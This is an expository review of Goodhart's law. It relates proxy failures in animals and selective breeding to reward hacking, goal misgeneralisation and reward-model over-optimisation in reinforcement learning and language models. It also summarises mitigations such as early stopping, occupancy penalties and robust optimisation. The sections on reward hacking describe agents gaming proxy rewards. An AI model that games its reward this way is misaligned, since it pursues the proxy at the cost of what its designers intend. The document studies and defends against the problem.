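Their remedy uses *regret*, the gap between the best possible score in a level and the score the agent gets. An adversary picks the levels with the highest regret for the agent to train on. An agent that ignores cheese outside the corner has high regret wherever the cheese has moved, so such levels soon fill its training. In theory this works completely, because the agent can see which level it is in. An ideal policy would therefore have no regret anywhere, and a policy within ε of that ideal loses at most ε in any level, and so in any mix of levels.

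Practical versions fell short of the theory but usually beat random training. In the corner world, all of them produced agents that sought the cheese when only 1% of the original levels separated the goals. The best version also edited levels to make similar ones and used a separate program to calculate the best possible score. It worked in all three worlds even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals.

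That program gives the right answer for every level, which is hard to get outside a grid world. Without it, the adversary has to estimate the best possible score from the best score the agent has achieved. In the keys world, chests are scarce in the levels that matter, so the agent seldom gets a high score by chance. The estimate was misleading there, and the editing method did worse than random training. If no level separates the goals, the adversary has nothing to amplify unless its edits can create one. The method also needs a reward that is still correct in these rare levels.

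*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that agents that set themselves intermediate targets should misgeneralise less if they have a component for rejecting infeasible ones. This would help when an agent aims at something it can't reach, but the mouse can reach its corner, so the component wouldn't help there.

### Getting out of a trap

Learning can stop an individual from following a misleading proxy only if it survives its mistake and can detect it. Dragonflies mistake oil for water, and those that land on it get stuck and die. A mayfly is unlikely to find out what happened to her eggs. Buntings could in principle learn from a robbed nest, but the older males' preference for clearings with a lot of edge suggests that experience doesn't reliably drive them away.

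One of Shah and colleagues' agents did escape by learning. It earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. At first it was so clumsy that getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Then it became good enough to clear nearly the whole forest, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave trees alone when few remained, and both the forest and its reward recovered. The recovery depended on a few new trees growing even on bare ground. When the researchers prevented this, the agent still drove the trees to extinction, and no later learning could bring them back.

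Evolution can also remove a harmful preference if enough individuals survive in the meantime. Schlaepfer and colleagues note that a trap can lead to extinction if a population falls below a critical size before it adapts.

A small difference in how many animals already ignore the proxy can decide whether a population survives. In a hypothetical population of 10,000 birds that would normally multiply by 1.2 each generation, a new trap kills half of those attracted to it before they breed. Birds that like the trap now multiply by 0.6, while a few that inherit an indifference to it still multiply by 1.2. If 1% are indifferent at the start, the population falls to about 600 in the eighth generation and then grows. If only 0.5% are indifferent, it falls to about 360. A population that needs at least 500 birds to sustain itself would survive in the first case and die out in the second.

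A mild trap is safer but lasts longer. If it catches 4% of the birds that like it instead of 50%, the indifferent birds take about 113 generations to grow from 1% to 50% of the population, compared with about seven for the severe trap. Robertson and Hutto likewise remark that a trap covering a small part of the habitat exerts little selection and may persist. The calculation ignores crowding and assumes chicks always inherit their parents' preference, so real populations could adapt more slowly.

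Animals can respond to a changed environment through both learning and evolution. *Introduced species as evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Sherman and colleagues, 2005) discusses how native animals might respond in these ways to an invasive species, and proposes ways to manage both species so that they can coexist where eradicating the invader is unrealistic.

### What remains of an old goal after retraining

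The CoinRun agents could not correct their proxy during the test, because their training had already ended. They would need retraining, and learning a new goal doesn't necessarily erase the old one. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with agents that learned to reach a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. Some then trained on a second object. The test mazes offered every pair from a set of 24 objects, including a colour and two shapes that no agent had seen in training.

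The agents' choices turned out to be orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score, s, for each agent, and modelled the chance that the agent picks A over B as

1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Training had not required the agents to be consistent about objects they had never had to choose between.

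Shape usually mattered more than colour, which seems to contradict the yellow gem result. But the strength of the effect also depended on the particular shape or colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, so a test with one gem and one line can't establish that networks in general favour colour.

Features of the first goal kept their value after the second stage of training, even when the second goal didn't share them. Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's score is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the goal's score to a fixed level, and the more noticeable features account for more of the increase.

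Suppose that level is 4, all values start at zero, and shape takes three times as much of any increase as colour. Training on a red cross gives "cross" a value of 3 and "red" a value of 1. If the agent then trains on a red diamond, the object already scores 1 for being red, so training adds only 3 more, raising "diamond" to 2.25 and "red" to 1.75. "Cross" is still worth 3 because no crosses appeared in the second stage. Offered a blue cross and a blue diamond, the agent would choose the cross about 68% of the time that it reached either, although it had most recently trained to find diamonds.

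The full model uses the same 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents, each of which has a network of 4.8 million parameters. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents trained on one goal, it also predicted the preferences of agents trained on two. But a version that ignored the order of training did nearly as well, so order probably accounts for only a small part of the differences between agents. All the agents shared one type of network, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze.

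Under this model, training could also weaken an old goal. If crosses appeared in the second stage but earned nothing, choosing them would get in the way of reaching the diamond, and training would lower their value.

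## Can stronger selection make adaptation slower?

The traps in the last section came from a change in the environment, but noise can weaken a proxy even in a constant environment. Suppose one bacterium has genes that make it slightly better than its neighbours at swimming up a gradient. It may still arrive after them because it happened to tumble at the wrong moments. Selection acts on the cell's phenotype, which here is how well it climbed the gradient, but its offspring inherit only its genotype. The phenotype is therefore a proxy for the genotype that also partly reflects luck.

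### One round of selection

Suppose an organism's phenotype is its inherited value plus random noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. Then, on average, only half of any visible advantage is inherited. This is the same effect as with the forager's noisy sense of smell (regressional Goodhart).

Breeders use the same idea to predict how much a generation will improve:

R = h² × S, where S = i × σ.

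S is the average advantage of the chosen parents over the whole population, and R is the part of that advantage their offspring inherit. Heritability, h², is the share of the variation in phenotypes that comes from inherited differences, so here it is one half. The standard deviation of phenotypes is σ, and the selection intensity, i, is S divided by σ.

*Simulation of sugar kelp breeding* puts i at 0.94 when breeders keep the top 41.6% and at 1.74 when they keep the top 10.4%. If σ is 10 units, the parents in the milder scheme are 9.4 units above average and their offspring are 4.7 units above. In the harsher scheme, the parents are 17.4 units above average and their offspring are 8.7 units above. Harsher selection increases the shortfall between parents and offspring from 4.7 units to 8.7, but it still produces better offspring.

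Labrador breeders have been much less strict. *Genetic Evaluation of Hip Score in UK Labrador Retrievers* estimates a selection intensity of only 0.27 from the rate at which the dogs' hips improved, using a heritability of 0.35 and 4.3 years per generation. That is equivalent to rejecting just the worst 15% of dogs. By the same equation, breeding from the top 10.4% would have improved hips about six times as fast. In simulations, selecting on estimates of the dogs' inherited values, which are less noisy than their own hip scores, worked better than selecting on the scores, and the advantage grew as selection became stricter.

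*Eleven generations of selection for the duration of fertility*, a study of ducks, notes that the breeder's equation is valid in principle for only one generation, but selection often keeps working for longer. The ducks gained an average of 39.6% of a genetic standard deviation per generation up to the eighth generation and 37% up to the twelfth. In *Changes in Susceptibility to Urethane-Induced Lung Tumours Produced by Selective Breeding*, nine generations of selection raised one mouse strain's susceptibility score from 2.55 to 4.99, and six generations lowered another's from 2.75 to 0.82. These results show that selection on a noisy trait can work for many generations, but not whether a stricter scheme would have worked better.

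### When the highest scores are mostly luck

A higher score is always a better sign with normally distributed noise, but not with some other kinds of noise. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study a measure M that equals the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ. What happens among the candidates with the highest M depends on the tail of ξ, meaning how quickly large errors become rare.

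A candidate whose goal value is g passes a cutoff m only if its error is at least m − g. A good candidate therefore needs a smaller error than a poor one, but how much this helps depends on the noise. The table shows how many times more likely a candidate with G = 1 is to pass than one with G = 0.

| Noise | Cutoff 2 | Cutoff 4 | Cutoff 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 7 | 43 | About 15,000 |
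| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law, density falling as 1/x⁴ from x = 1 | 8 | 2.4 | 1.4 |

A very high score is strong evidence of quality when the noise is normally distributed. When the noise is exponential, raising the cutoff from 2 to 10 adds no evidence. When it follows a power law, huge errors are more common, and raising the cutoff weakens the evidence because almost everyone who passes has had a huge error in their favor.

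El-Mhamdi and Hoang explain the power-law case with a calculation that extends to other noise, as long as the noise is independent of the goal. Let e(x) be the average amount by which errors larger than x exceed x. Among candidates that pass the cutoff, those with goal value g have an average score of

m + e(m − g).

If e(x) shrinks as x grows, as it does for normal noise, better candidates still score higher on average among those that pass, so the score remains informative. If e(x) is constant, as it is for exponential noise, scores above a high enough cutoff are uninformative. If e(x) grows, better candidates score lower on average among those that pass, because poor candidates need larger errors to reach the cutoff and larger errors tend to exceed it by more. Raising the cutoff further then lowers the average goal value.

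Sometimes the goal has a heavy tail too. Suppose the density of the goal falls as 1/gᵃ and that of the discrepancy as 1/xᵇ, with a and b both above 3. If a is smaller than b, extreme scores come mostly from extreme goal values, and the correlation between measure and goal among the top candidates approaches 1. If a is larger than b, extreme scores come mostly from extreme discrepancies, and the correlation turns negative.

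Selection on a proxy can keep improving the goal even as the correlation between them falls. Suppose the proxy is the goal value plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. The correlation is 0.71 across all candidates but only about 0.30 among the top 1%, whose scores are so similar that the differences between them are mostly noise. Their average goal value is still 1.9 standard deviations above the overall mean, and it keeps rising with the cutoff. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this case benign.

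Selection can do only limited harm if the noise is independent of the goal. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example with power-law noise and a goal between 0 and 1, the average goal value first rises as selection gets stronger, then falls back towards what a random choice would give. The average can fall much further if poor candidates have larger errors. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, doubling an already high cutoff can cut the average to about a quarter of its previous value, and the average approaches the worst possible value as the cutoff rises further.

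The point where harm starts is harder to predict. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that even with a correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14% might be counterproductive. But in one of their examples with two power laws, following the same rule would mean stopping near the top 0.4%, while the harm started only around the top one in four million, so the rule is more a warning about heavy tails than a usable limit.

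### Ten parents or ten thousand

A single round of harsher selection never lowers the average inherited value when the noise is normally distributed. But harsher selection can slow adaptation over many generations, as Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues found in *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (2026).

In their model, each generation has N offspring, and the K with the highest phenotypes become the parents of the next N. A child's genotype is a number equal to its parent's plus a random mutation. Its phenotype is that number plus fresh noise, which its children don't inherit. The researchers write K as N^γ, so a smaller γ means stronger selection. With N at 100,000, a γ of 0.2 means 10 parents, 0.5 means 316 and 0.8 means 10,000.

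Talyigás and colleagues simulated populations of this size and measured how fast the average genotype rose. At a given level of noise, lowering γ, which makes selection harsher, sped up adaptation until γ reached a critical value, γc. Lowering it further slowed adaptation. They call the range above γc "selection of the fittest" and the range below it "selection of the luckiest". Both ranges appeared whether mutations and noise followed normal distributions or Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak and exponential tails.

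For the Laplace case, they also derived the speed in very large populations. It depends on μ, the spread of mutations divided by the spread of the noise, so a high μ means little noise. Let k be 1/μ rounded down to a whole number. Then

γc = k/(k + 1) × (1 − μ/(2 − kμ)),

and the speed, measured in units of log N per generation, is

1 − γ when γ is above γc, and 2γ/(k(2 − (k + 1)μ)) when it is below.

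The formula becomes simple when the noise is three times as wide as the mutations (μ = 1/3). The critical value is then 1/2, and the speed is the smaller of γ and 1 − γ, so the average genotype rises each generation by the smaller of log K and log(N/K). Adaptation needs both many parents and many offspring per parent, but with N fixed, increasing one reduces the other.

The next table gives the results of their equations for 100,000 offspring at this level of noise. All values are relative to the best genotype among the previous parents, in units of the average mutation size.

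| Parents | Offspring per parent | Best newborn genotype | Phenotype needed to survive | Best surviving genotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | +9.2 | +23.0 | +2.3 |
| 316 | 316 | +5.8 | +5.8 | +5.8 |
| 10,000 | 10 | +2.3 | −4.6 | +2.3 |

With 10 parents, the best parent has 10,000 offspring, and one of them is likely to have a very good mutation. But that newborn has only roughly a 1 in 100 chance of getting the 13.8 units of luck it needs to reach the required phenotype. About 1,000 of its siblings have a more modest genotype, near +2.3. Each of these needs even more luck and has a chance of roughly 1 in 1,000, but there are so many of them that at least one will probably reach the required phenotype. The best genotype is usually lost because only one newborn carries it.

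With 10,000 parents, each parent has only ten offspring, so the best newborn is only 2.3 units ahead. But the required phenotype is so low that this newborn survives without needing luck. Adaptation is fastest at 316 parents, where the required phenotype exactly equals the best newborn's.

This is also why harsher selection can help in one generation but hurt over many. The ten highest phenotypes are always among the ten thousand highest, so keeping only those ten can raise the average genotype of the parents but can never raise the best one, and often loses it. That loss matters because later generations build mostly on the genotypes near the top.

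### Noise and diversity

The noisier the phenotype, the more parents a population needs to adapt as fast as possible. The formula gives an optimum of about 27 parents out of 100,000 when μ is 0.6, 316 when it is 1/3, and about 12,000 when it is 0.1. When μ is above 1, γc is zero. Large mutations are then more common than equally large errors, so an exceptional phenotype usually reflects an exceptional genotype, and harsher selection keeps speeding up adaptation. As in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's analysis, the outcome depends on whether the goal or the noise has the heavier tail.

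Less noise always speeds up adaptation in this model, but it can either lower or raise genetic diversity. Talyigás and colleagues measured diversity by counting the generations back to the most recent common ancestor of two random individuals, since lineages that split earlier have had more time to become different. For a fixed γ, reducing the noise first lowered diversity and then raised it. In the Laplace simulations, diversity was lowest near the boundary between the two ranges.

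In the "luckiest" range, they estimate the average time back to the common ancestor at about 1/μ generations, whatever the population size, or about three generations when μ is 1/3. The time is short because the whole population soon descends from a few individuals with extreme genotypes. In the "fittest" range, every newborn in a leading group survives, and less noise makes that group larger, so more lineages persist. With 10,000 parents selected from 100,000 offspring, their formula gives about seven generations. These estimates come from a related model that is easier to solve, but they match the simulations reasonably well.

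Desmarais, Schertzer and Talyigás (2025), in *K-Branching Random Walk with Noisy Selection*, strengthened the mathematical support for the result about speed. In their version, selection draws survivors at random, with better odds for higher genotypes, instead of ranking noisy phenotypes. They proved that the steady state has the same two ranges and the same formula for the critical value. They have not yet proved that the long-run speed of a finite population approaches the formula's value.

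Any approach is also very slow. In the solvable model, the error in the "luckiest" range shrinks in proportion to 1/log N, so increasing the number of offspring from 100,000 to ten billion would only halve it. For populations of a realistic size, the simulations are therefore better evidence than the formula, and the table above is a guide to the pattern but not to exact values.

### Fewer parents or more candidates?

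Breeders can make selection stricter by keeping fewer parents (K) or by testing more candidates (N). In the model's "luckiest" range, the speed of adaptation depends on the noise and on K but not on N, so keeping fewer parents slows adaptation, while testing more candidates does not change its speed.

A simulation of oil palm breeding in *Long-term genomic selection for heterosis without dominance in multiplicative traits* fits this distinction. The number of selected palms stayed the same while the number of candidates rose from 120 to 300, so the share selected fell from 16.7% to 6.7%. Selection became less accurate, but yearly progress rose by 12.8% under one method and by a statistically insignificant 7.1% under another. The result doesn't contradict Talyigás and colleagues, because the number of parents didn't fall.

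Keeping few parents can also reduce long-term gains when there is no noise. *Impact of Genomic Prediction Model, Selection Intensity, and Breeding Strategy* simulated 200 cycles of soybean breeding. When selection used the plants' true breeding values and took place within families, keeping 7.5% to 10% of them led to better plants in the long run than keeping 2.5% or 5%. Luck in the phenotype can't explain this difference. A likely reason is that strict selection discards useful gene variants carried by otherwise mediocre plants. Finding that an intermediate selection strength works best would therefore not be enough to confirm that lucky phenotypes were the cause.

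### From the model to living populations

Talyigás and colleagues' model has one trait, a constant population and noise with the same distribution for every genotype. Mutations are as likely to improve the trait as to worsen it, and the trait can improve without limit. In real organisms, harmful mutations are generally more common than helpful ones, so the model probably makes lost genotypes too easy to replace. The model also suits species that have huge numbers of young better than mammals or birds, because a scheme with ten parents requires each parent to have 10,000 offspring.

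The researchers also tried a version with sexual reproduction, in which each child starts from the average of two randomly chosen parents' genotypes. When μ was between 1/2 and 1, adaptation was again fastest at an intermediate strength of selection, though the best strength varied with the noise in a more complicated way. When μ was below 1/2, the speed was zero on the scale of log N, though slower progress was still possible. Sexual populations always adapted more slowly than asexual ones in this model.

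The equation suggests that this is because a child with an outstanding starting point usually needs two outstanding parents. If 1 parent in 1,000 is that good, only about 1 pair in a million has two of them. But the model treats the whole genotype as one number, so it can't represent one of the main advantages of sex, combining good variants of different genes. Talyigás and colleagues studied this version only numerically and left its mathematics for later.

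They propose testing the theory in microbes, with an experiment modelled on Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiments. The microbes would swim through a tube with a nutrient gradient, and only the fastest would reproduce. Selection would continue for many generations, with a different fraction reproducing in each population.

If the theory is right, populations with very few parents might lead at first but should later fall behind. To test whether luck in the rankings causes this, the experimenters could let several cells from each clone swim and rank the clones by their average times. Luck would then affect the rankings less, so the best number of parents should fall. If that number stayed the same, the loss of useful gene variants would be a better explanation.

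## When does more training on a proxy reward lower the true reward?

In the last section, harsher selection backfired because luck determined which agents ranked highest. Training a single agent can backfire without any luck, even in an environment that never changes, if the reward function differs from what the designer wants and the agent starts to run out of ways to improve. Here the reward itself is wrong, whereas in CoinRun the reward was correct but the agent learned the wrong goal.

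### A policy as a point

Researchers usually describe an agent's world as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. A discount factor usually makes later rewards count for less.

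Suppose an engineer trains a simulated forager in a world with two states, day and night, which alternate regardless of what the forager does. In each state it can forage or rest. The engineer wants it to thrive, but she uses a proxy reward that counts only the food it finds. The true reward also subtracts 2 units for each night it spends outside, because predators hunt at night.

| | Proxy reward | True reward |
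|---|---|---|
| Forage by day | 2 | 2 |
| Forage by night | 1 | −1 |
| Rest | 0 | 0 |

Let x be the share of days on which the forager goes out, and y the share of nights. Every policy is a point (x, y) in a square with sides of length 1. A forager that acts at random is at the centre, (0.5, 0.5), and the corners are the four deterministic policies. Without discounting, the average proxy reward for one day and night is 2x + y, and the average true reward is 2x − y. Both are linear, so a given step changes each reward by the same amount wherever it starts.

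The same construction works for any Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. A policy's *occupancy measure* lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding up the results gives the policy's total reward. The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Its corners correspond to deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. With S states and A actions, the polytope has S × (A − 1) dimensions, so the forager's has two. It is seldom as regular as a square, because actions normally affect which states come next.

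### Why the true reward turns down

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use this picture to explain why training can first raise the true reward and then lower it. They consider a learning process that always moves the policy in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Well inside the polytope, the policy can move in any direction, so it moves exactly in the proxy's direction. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, the true reward rises too. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the polytope, where some action has become as frequent or as rare as it can be. The policy then has to move along the face, and the direction along it that raises the proxy fastest may lower the true reward.

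For the forager, the proxy rises fastest in the direction (2, 1), because going out by day yields twice as much food as going out at night. Starting from the centre, training moves the policy to (1, 0.75), and the true reward rises from 0.5 to 1.25. The forager now goes out every day, so it can only collect more food by going out on more nights. Going out every night, at (1, 1), raises the proxy from 2.75 to 3 but lowers the true reward from 1.25 to 1. Going out at night did harm from the start, but at first the gain from day foraging outweighed it. The best policy, at (1, 0), has a true reward of 2, and training never brings the forager near it.

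A small change in the proxy can change where training ends. If the engineer had set the proxy reward for a night outside at 0.1, the forager would still have ended up going out every night. At −0.1, it would have stayed in every night and earned the full 2. Karwowski and colleagues describe the same kind of threshold, where the end point of training jumps from one corner to another.

The path changes direction each time it meets a new face, so the true reward can switch between rising and falling more than once. With a third state, dusk, in which foraging is worth half a unit under both rewards, the true reward climbs from 0.75 to 1.56, falls to 1.38 while the forager takes up more night foraging, and recovers to 1.50 once only dusk is left to improve. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gained per unit of distance never increases along such a path. Later stretches therefore point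 further from the proxy's own direction, which makes a decline in the true reward more likely.

### How often the reversal occurs

They looked for reversals in four kinds of small world: plain grids, grids with a cliff the agent can slip off, worlds with random transitions, and branching trees. In each world, they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and made ten proxies by blending the two in different proportions.

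They measure optimisation pressure by how strongly the finished policy favours reward over randomness, not by training time. A number α controls this. In one method, the agent receives a bonus of α times the entropy, or unpredictability, of its choices. In the other, it picks each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q is the expected reward from that action if the agent acts optimally afterwards. The pressure is e^(−α), which runs from 0 for random behaviour to 1 for a policy that only maximises the proxy.

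Both methods produce the same policies in the forager's world. The reversal also appears there, but the peak is lower than on the steepest path.

| Pressure | Days spent foraging | Nights spent foraging | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.14 | 73% | 62% | 2.08 | 0.84 |
| 0.37 | 88% | 73% | 2.49 | 1.03 |
| 0.55 | 97% | 84% | 2.77 | 1.09 |
| 0.78 | almost 100% | 98% | 2.98 | 1.02 |
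| 1 | 100% | 100% | 3.00 | 1.00 |

Karwowski and colleagues counted a reversal whenever the true reward was lower at full pressure than at some lesser pressure. This happened in 19.3% of their 30,400 cases. Small drops were much more common than large ones. Proxies further from the true reward tended to produce larger drops and earlier peaks. The number of states made no clear difference.

The 19.3% figure is a poor guide to how often real projects run into this, because a designer's mistakes are not random blends of two reward functions. The worlds were also small enough to solve almost exactly, so the experiments show where optimisation leads. It is a reasonable assumption, but still an assumption, that ordinary learning algorithms follow roughly the steepest path there.

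### Stopping before the turn

The geometry suggests a rule for when to stop. Suppose the engineer doesn't know the true reward but is sure that it points within some angle θ of the proxy. A step at an angle φ to the proxy may then be at an angle of up to φ + θ to the true reward, and any step at more than 90 degrees to the true reward lowers it. So training should stop before the first step that points more than 90° − θ away from the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues write this as stopping when

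(proxy reward gained) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's direction).

(The loop in their printed pseudocode has the inequality the wrong way round. The version in their theorem is right.)

The forager's proxy and true reward are θ = 53 degrees apart, so the limit is 37 degrees. The first leg runs along the proxy's direction, which is within the limit. The second is at 63 degrees to the proxy, which exceeds it, so training stops at (1, 0.75), where the true reward peaks.

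The rule guarantees that no step has lowered the true reward, whichever reward within the angle θ is the true one. If the proxy gained per unit of distance keeps shrinking, as it does on the steepest path, the stopping point also has the highest worst-case true reward of any point along the path. Otherwise, the rule may stop too early, but it still prevents a decline. The rule gives no protection if the bound on θ is too small. If the engineer believed θ was at most 25 degrees, the limit would be 65 degrees and the forager would keep going into the night.

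This caution lowers the true reward. If there were no predators, the proxy would be exactly right, but the rule would still stop the forager at 2.75 instead of 3, because it uses no information that distinguishes the two situations. In the experiments, the rule prevented every reversal, but the average loss of true reward ranged from about 10% in the random worlds to about 44% in the cliff worlds. The median loss in the random worlds was about 0.1%, so the average loss comes from a minority of runs that stopped far too soon. Since four out of five cases had no reversal, a designer who only wants a high average would often do better to train to the end. The rule makes sense where a decline would be much worse than a missed gain.

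### When can a proxy never mislead?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, consider a stronger kind of safety, in which training on the proxy needs no stopping rule. They call a pair of reward functions *hackable* if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such policies exist, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

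Skalse and colleagues prove that, on any set of policies that contains an open set, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same total. Both kinds of pair are of little use, and a reward that gives every policy the same total can't guide learning at all. An open set is roughly some policy together with every small change to it. The set of all stochastic policies, those that may choose at random, contains one.

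The condition is demanding because it allows no error in the relative size of the rewards. Suppose the nights are safe, so that the true reward is 2x + y, and the engineer's only mistake is to reward a night's foraging with 1.1 instead of 1. If the forager goes out on 10.5 percentage points fewer days and 20 points more nights, the true reward changes by −0.21 + 0.20 = −0.01, and the proxy by −0.21 + 0.22 = +0.01. Whenever two rewards point in even slightly different directions, some small change to a stochastic policy raises one and lowers the other. It doesn't help to consider only policies that score close to the best on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, because both sets still contain an open set.

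Yet training on this proxy would do no harm. From the centre, the steepest path leads to the corner where the forager goes out every day and every night. The true reward rises all the way, and that corner is best under both rewards. A pair of rewards is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy but lowers the true reward, even if training never makes that change. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict" and suggest weighting such changes by how likely training is to come across them.

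### What restricting the policies changes

If the forager may only use its four deterministic policies, useful unhackable proxies exist. With safe nights, the true rewards are 0 for always resting, 1 for going out only at night, 2 for going out only by day and 3 for both. A proxy that gives 1 for going out by day and ignores the nights scores these policies 0, 0, 1 and 1, which never contradicts the true order. But it can contradict the true order if the forager may also mix policies, going out on only some days or nights. The proxy scores going out on 60% of days and no nights higher (0.6) than going out on half the days and every night (0.5), although the true rewards are 1.2 and 2.

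Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy like this exists for any true reward whenever the set of policies is finite and at least two of them behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition they overlooked, that the policies' points must not all lie on one line. Along a line, every reward rises, falls or stays constant, so two rewards that both vary must agree on every comparison or disagree on every one. The paper also extends the impossibility result to agents that have the right reward but plan with a wrong model of the world. For these agents, there is no general guarantee even when the set of policies is finite.

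A safe proxy can be hard to find even when one is known to exist. In Skalse and colleagues' example, a robot cleans some of three rooms, each worth 1. Rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom is safe, but rewarding it only for the attic is not, because the proxy then prefers a clean attic to a clean bedroom and kitchen. If the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, a reward of 1 for each room is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same reward is unsafe, because it favors cleaning the attic and bedroom over cleaning the kitchen, which is now worth more than both together. To know whether she can leave out a detail, the designer needs to know roughly what it is worth.

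Some guarantees cover very few policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired proxy can't be hacked relative to a set of two policies, the proxy's best policy and a reference policy.

A more flexible restriction is to keep the agent close to a policy that already behaves acceptably. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use such a base policy to define reward hacking. Their definition requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters, and it counts as hacking only if optimising the proxy ends with *less* true reward than the base policy had. By this definition the forager in predator country is not hacking. Its two rewards have a correlation of about 0.62 under a random base policy, and full training still doubles the true reward from 0.5 to 1. The same forager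 suffers a reversal in Karwowski and colleagues' sense, and Skalse and colleagues would call its rewards hackable, so a claim that "reward hacking" occurred should state which definition it uses.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that subtracting a suitable penalty from the proxy gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The penalty depends on how far the new policy's occupancy measure departs from the base policy's. Developers more often penalise changes in the agent's choice of actions, but a small change in those choices can lead to very different states. The occupancy penalty worked better in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control, and in training a language model.

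Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train against the worst true reward that has a given correlation r with the proxy. They show that

improvement ≥ r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²).

Here P is how much more proxy reward the new policy earns than the reference policy, and χ² is the average squared proportional change in how often it takes each action in each state. Rewards are measured in standard deviations under the reference policy.

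In units of reward, the formula guarantees the forager an improvement of 0.62 at the point where early stopping halts training, and the real improvement there is 0.75. At the end of training, the guaranteed and real improvements are both 0.50. The guarantee is highest, at 0.63, when the forager goes out every day and on about 80% of nights. Training for the worst case would therefore avoid most of the decline, but it would never teach the forager to stay in at night, because neither the proxy nor the correlation indicates that it should. The designer also has to supply r, and the bound only covers policies that stay within situations the reference policy encounters.

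### Over-optimising a reward model

Language model developers often learn their proxy from data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score highly on it. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one reward model as a "gold standard" and trained language models against a second one that had learned from it. According to Karwowski and colleagues, the gold-standard score rose and then fell, and the fall was less steep when the second reward model was larger or had learned from more data. The faces of a polytope may explain part of this, but a learned reward model has a further weakness because training can push the language model towards answers unlike any the reward model learned from.

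The usual safeguard is to penalize the language model for moving its output probabilities away from where they started, as measured by KL divergence. This can fail when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a proof that in such cases there is always a policy with an arbitrarily high proxy reward, a small penalty and a low true reward.

Developers can also over-optimise without any training, by generating n answers and keeping the one the reward model scores highest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that as n grows, the average true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. It changed direction once for the forager that smelled too many patches.

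Because the true reward has a single turning point as n grows, the best n is easy to search for, and Khalaf and colleagues provide an algorithm, HedgeTune, to find it. HedgeTune needs a sample of answers that already have both true and proxy scores. The theorem also does not apply to every kind of training, as the forager with a dusk shows.

If true scores only become available during training, the developer can watch for a decline in them. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) stop a run after two consecutive drops in an outside evaluation score and keep the best saved version. Of the runs this rule stopped, 98% were over-optimising, and it stopped only 1.5% of the healthy runs. A rule that stopped runs when the training loss levelled off caught 38% of the over-optimising runs and stopped 25% of the healthy ones.

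These figures come from a simulator in which Zhang and colleagues programmed 60% of the feedback runs to peak and then decline, so they are better evidence about the choice of signal than about real training. The rule also depends on frequent checks. When the simulator evaluated only after every 30% of training, stopping saved less than 1% of the computing time. In a run like that of the forager with a dusk, two drops in a row might also come just before a recovery.

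### Can anyone locate the breaking point beforehand?

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers can't predict when more training on a proxy will start to lower the true reward. They build on El-Mhamdi and Hoang's result that the harm depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between proxy and goal. Developers of general-purpose AI can't write their goal down mathematically, so they can't measure that gap. Maier and colleagues conclude that optimisation must be limited, for example by stopping early enough to leave a safety margin.

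The early-stopping rule is a counterexample to part of this argument, because it finds a safe stopping point even when the designer can't state the goal exactly. The designer only has to bound the angle between the goal and the proxy.

Maier and colleagues are largely right about the breaking point itself, however. The rule finds where a decline becomes *possible*, but the actual decline may come much later or never. The bound must also be estimated. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using the data behind a learned reward or expert judgements of the true reward, both of which are information about the goal. They also sketch a procedure that pauses training whenever the next step could be harmful, gets a better proxy and a tighter bound, and then continues. If these keep getting more accurate, the procedure ends at the best policy for the true reward. It finds the dangerous points one at a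 time during training, so they don't all have to be known in advance.

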